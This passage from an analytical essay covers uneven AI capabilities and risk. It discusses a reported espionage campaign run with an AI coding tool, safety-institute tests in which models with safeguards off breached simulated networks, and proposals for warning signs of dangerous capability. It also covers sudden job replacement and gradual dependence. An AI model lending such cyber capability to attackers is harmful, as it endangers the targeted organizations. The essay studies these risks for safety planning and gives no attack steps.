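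### Cyberattacks

Weak spots don't protect against misuse if the person misusing the system can fill the gaps. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organizations. According to the essay *defeatism as disempowerment*, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work independently, and the attackers did the parts that still needed people.

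Much of that dependence has since disappeared in tests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Both models had their safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company with people watching its network might well have stopped them. Even so, their success in every completed run is strong evidence that unreliability won't prevent long attacks.

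GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. A system can therefore be dangerous in one area while people still have to correct its ordinary office work. But this model's cyber skill isn't an isolated strength, because it also had the highest floor of any model tested on Humanity's First Exam. Its cyber result therefore doesn't show that a model with poor general abilities could do the same.

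Abilities can be uneven even within cybersecurity. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. That weakness would hardly matter to some attackers, because they could exploit known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed. The jump also made the hazard harder to forecast, since anyone relying on the trend would have expected this ability later.

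Some harms require more capable AI systems than others. *machines of ruthless efficiency* argues that large-scale phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, would need models hardly better than those available when it was written. Mass surveillance would need slightly better models, and mass unemployment much better ones. Phishing suits an unreliable system because the sender loses little when most messages fail.

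Strong programming ability could also help remove a system's other weak spots. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering work delays much of AI research, so a system that writes excellent code could speed it up even if its own research ideas were poor. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. People may therefore still be essential to AI research while the weak spots that make them essential disappear faster.

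### Does a rising floor warn of new peaks?

Morris and colleagues propose monitoring a system's baseline ability across skills for early warning of dangerous peaks. They call this baseline the floor, although in the tests above the word meant what a system does every time. They argue that a higher baseline gives a system a better foundation for developing a dangerous specialty, because a complex attack takes several skills together. On this view, improvement from poor to competent at everything could be a warning even if the model isn't yet exceptional at anything.

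The mechanism is plausible, but the claim is a conjecture. Morris and colleagues present no data on whether rises in the baseline come before new peaks. Testing this would require records of many skills over several generations of models. The baseline would have to predict the next peak better than simply extending the trend does. Showing that baselines and peaks both rise over time wouldn't be enough, because almost every AI ability has been rising.

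Recent models don't obviously support the claim. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws jumped in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1, a later and related model, was still inconsistent on about half of the question families in Humanity's First Exam. That exam is at best a rough proxy for general ability. Still, it would have been too late to start worrying about cyberattacks only after the simple mistakes disappeared.

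Morris and colleagues warn that tracking the baseline alone could leave people unprepared for sudden peaks, and they suggest that a large change in jaggedness may be an early sign of danger. Together, the two measures could flag nearly any substantial improvement as a warning, so they would be much more useful with thresholds tested against past models.

### Sudden replacement and gradual dependence

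Morris and colleagues also suggest that balanced systems might replace workers more suddenly than uneven ones. For example, a job might have five tasks, and a company might hand each task to AI once the system scores 100 on it. An uneven system scores 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 on the tasks, a balanced one scores 80 on all of them, and both improve by 10 points a year.

The uneven system can do one task now and takes over another each year, so people have four years to adapt. The balanced system can't take over anything for two years, and then it can do the whole job. The two have the same average score, so the difference comes entirely from how evenly their abilities are spread. The sudden change is a safety concern because the people who would have noticed the system's mistakes could all leave at once.

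Morris and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and no sufficiently balanced system exists to test it on. Companies also take time to reorganize, which would make the jump more gradual. Uneven systems can eliminate jobs well before they can do everything. If AI does four of the five tasks, one person might do the remaining task that five former colleagues used to do.

Some evidence supports the other half of the hypothesis, that uneven systems leave work for people. Witkin cites a study of 100,000 software developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, which found that AI coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code was evidently holding up releases, and people may still have been doing much of that work. But the study doesn't compare uneven systems with balanced ones.

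Skorburg expects the protection to end more gradually. Companies will make AI reliable partly by rebuilding human work around it, and some of those changes will be hard to reverse. Skorburg borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* risks, such as a sudden takeover, and *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society's ability to recover. Unreliability protects against decisive risks but may add to accumulative ones, because people keep using, and come to depend on, systems that make mistakes.

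Total harm can grow even as systems improve. Suppose a company uses an agent for tasks where a mistake costs $100, and the agent fails 5% of the time, for an average loss of $5 per task. A better agent fails only 0.5% of the time, so the company trusts it with decisions where a mistake costs $10,000. The average loss is now $50 per decision. If the company has also laid off the people who used to make those decisions, it will have trouble taking the work back from the agent.
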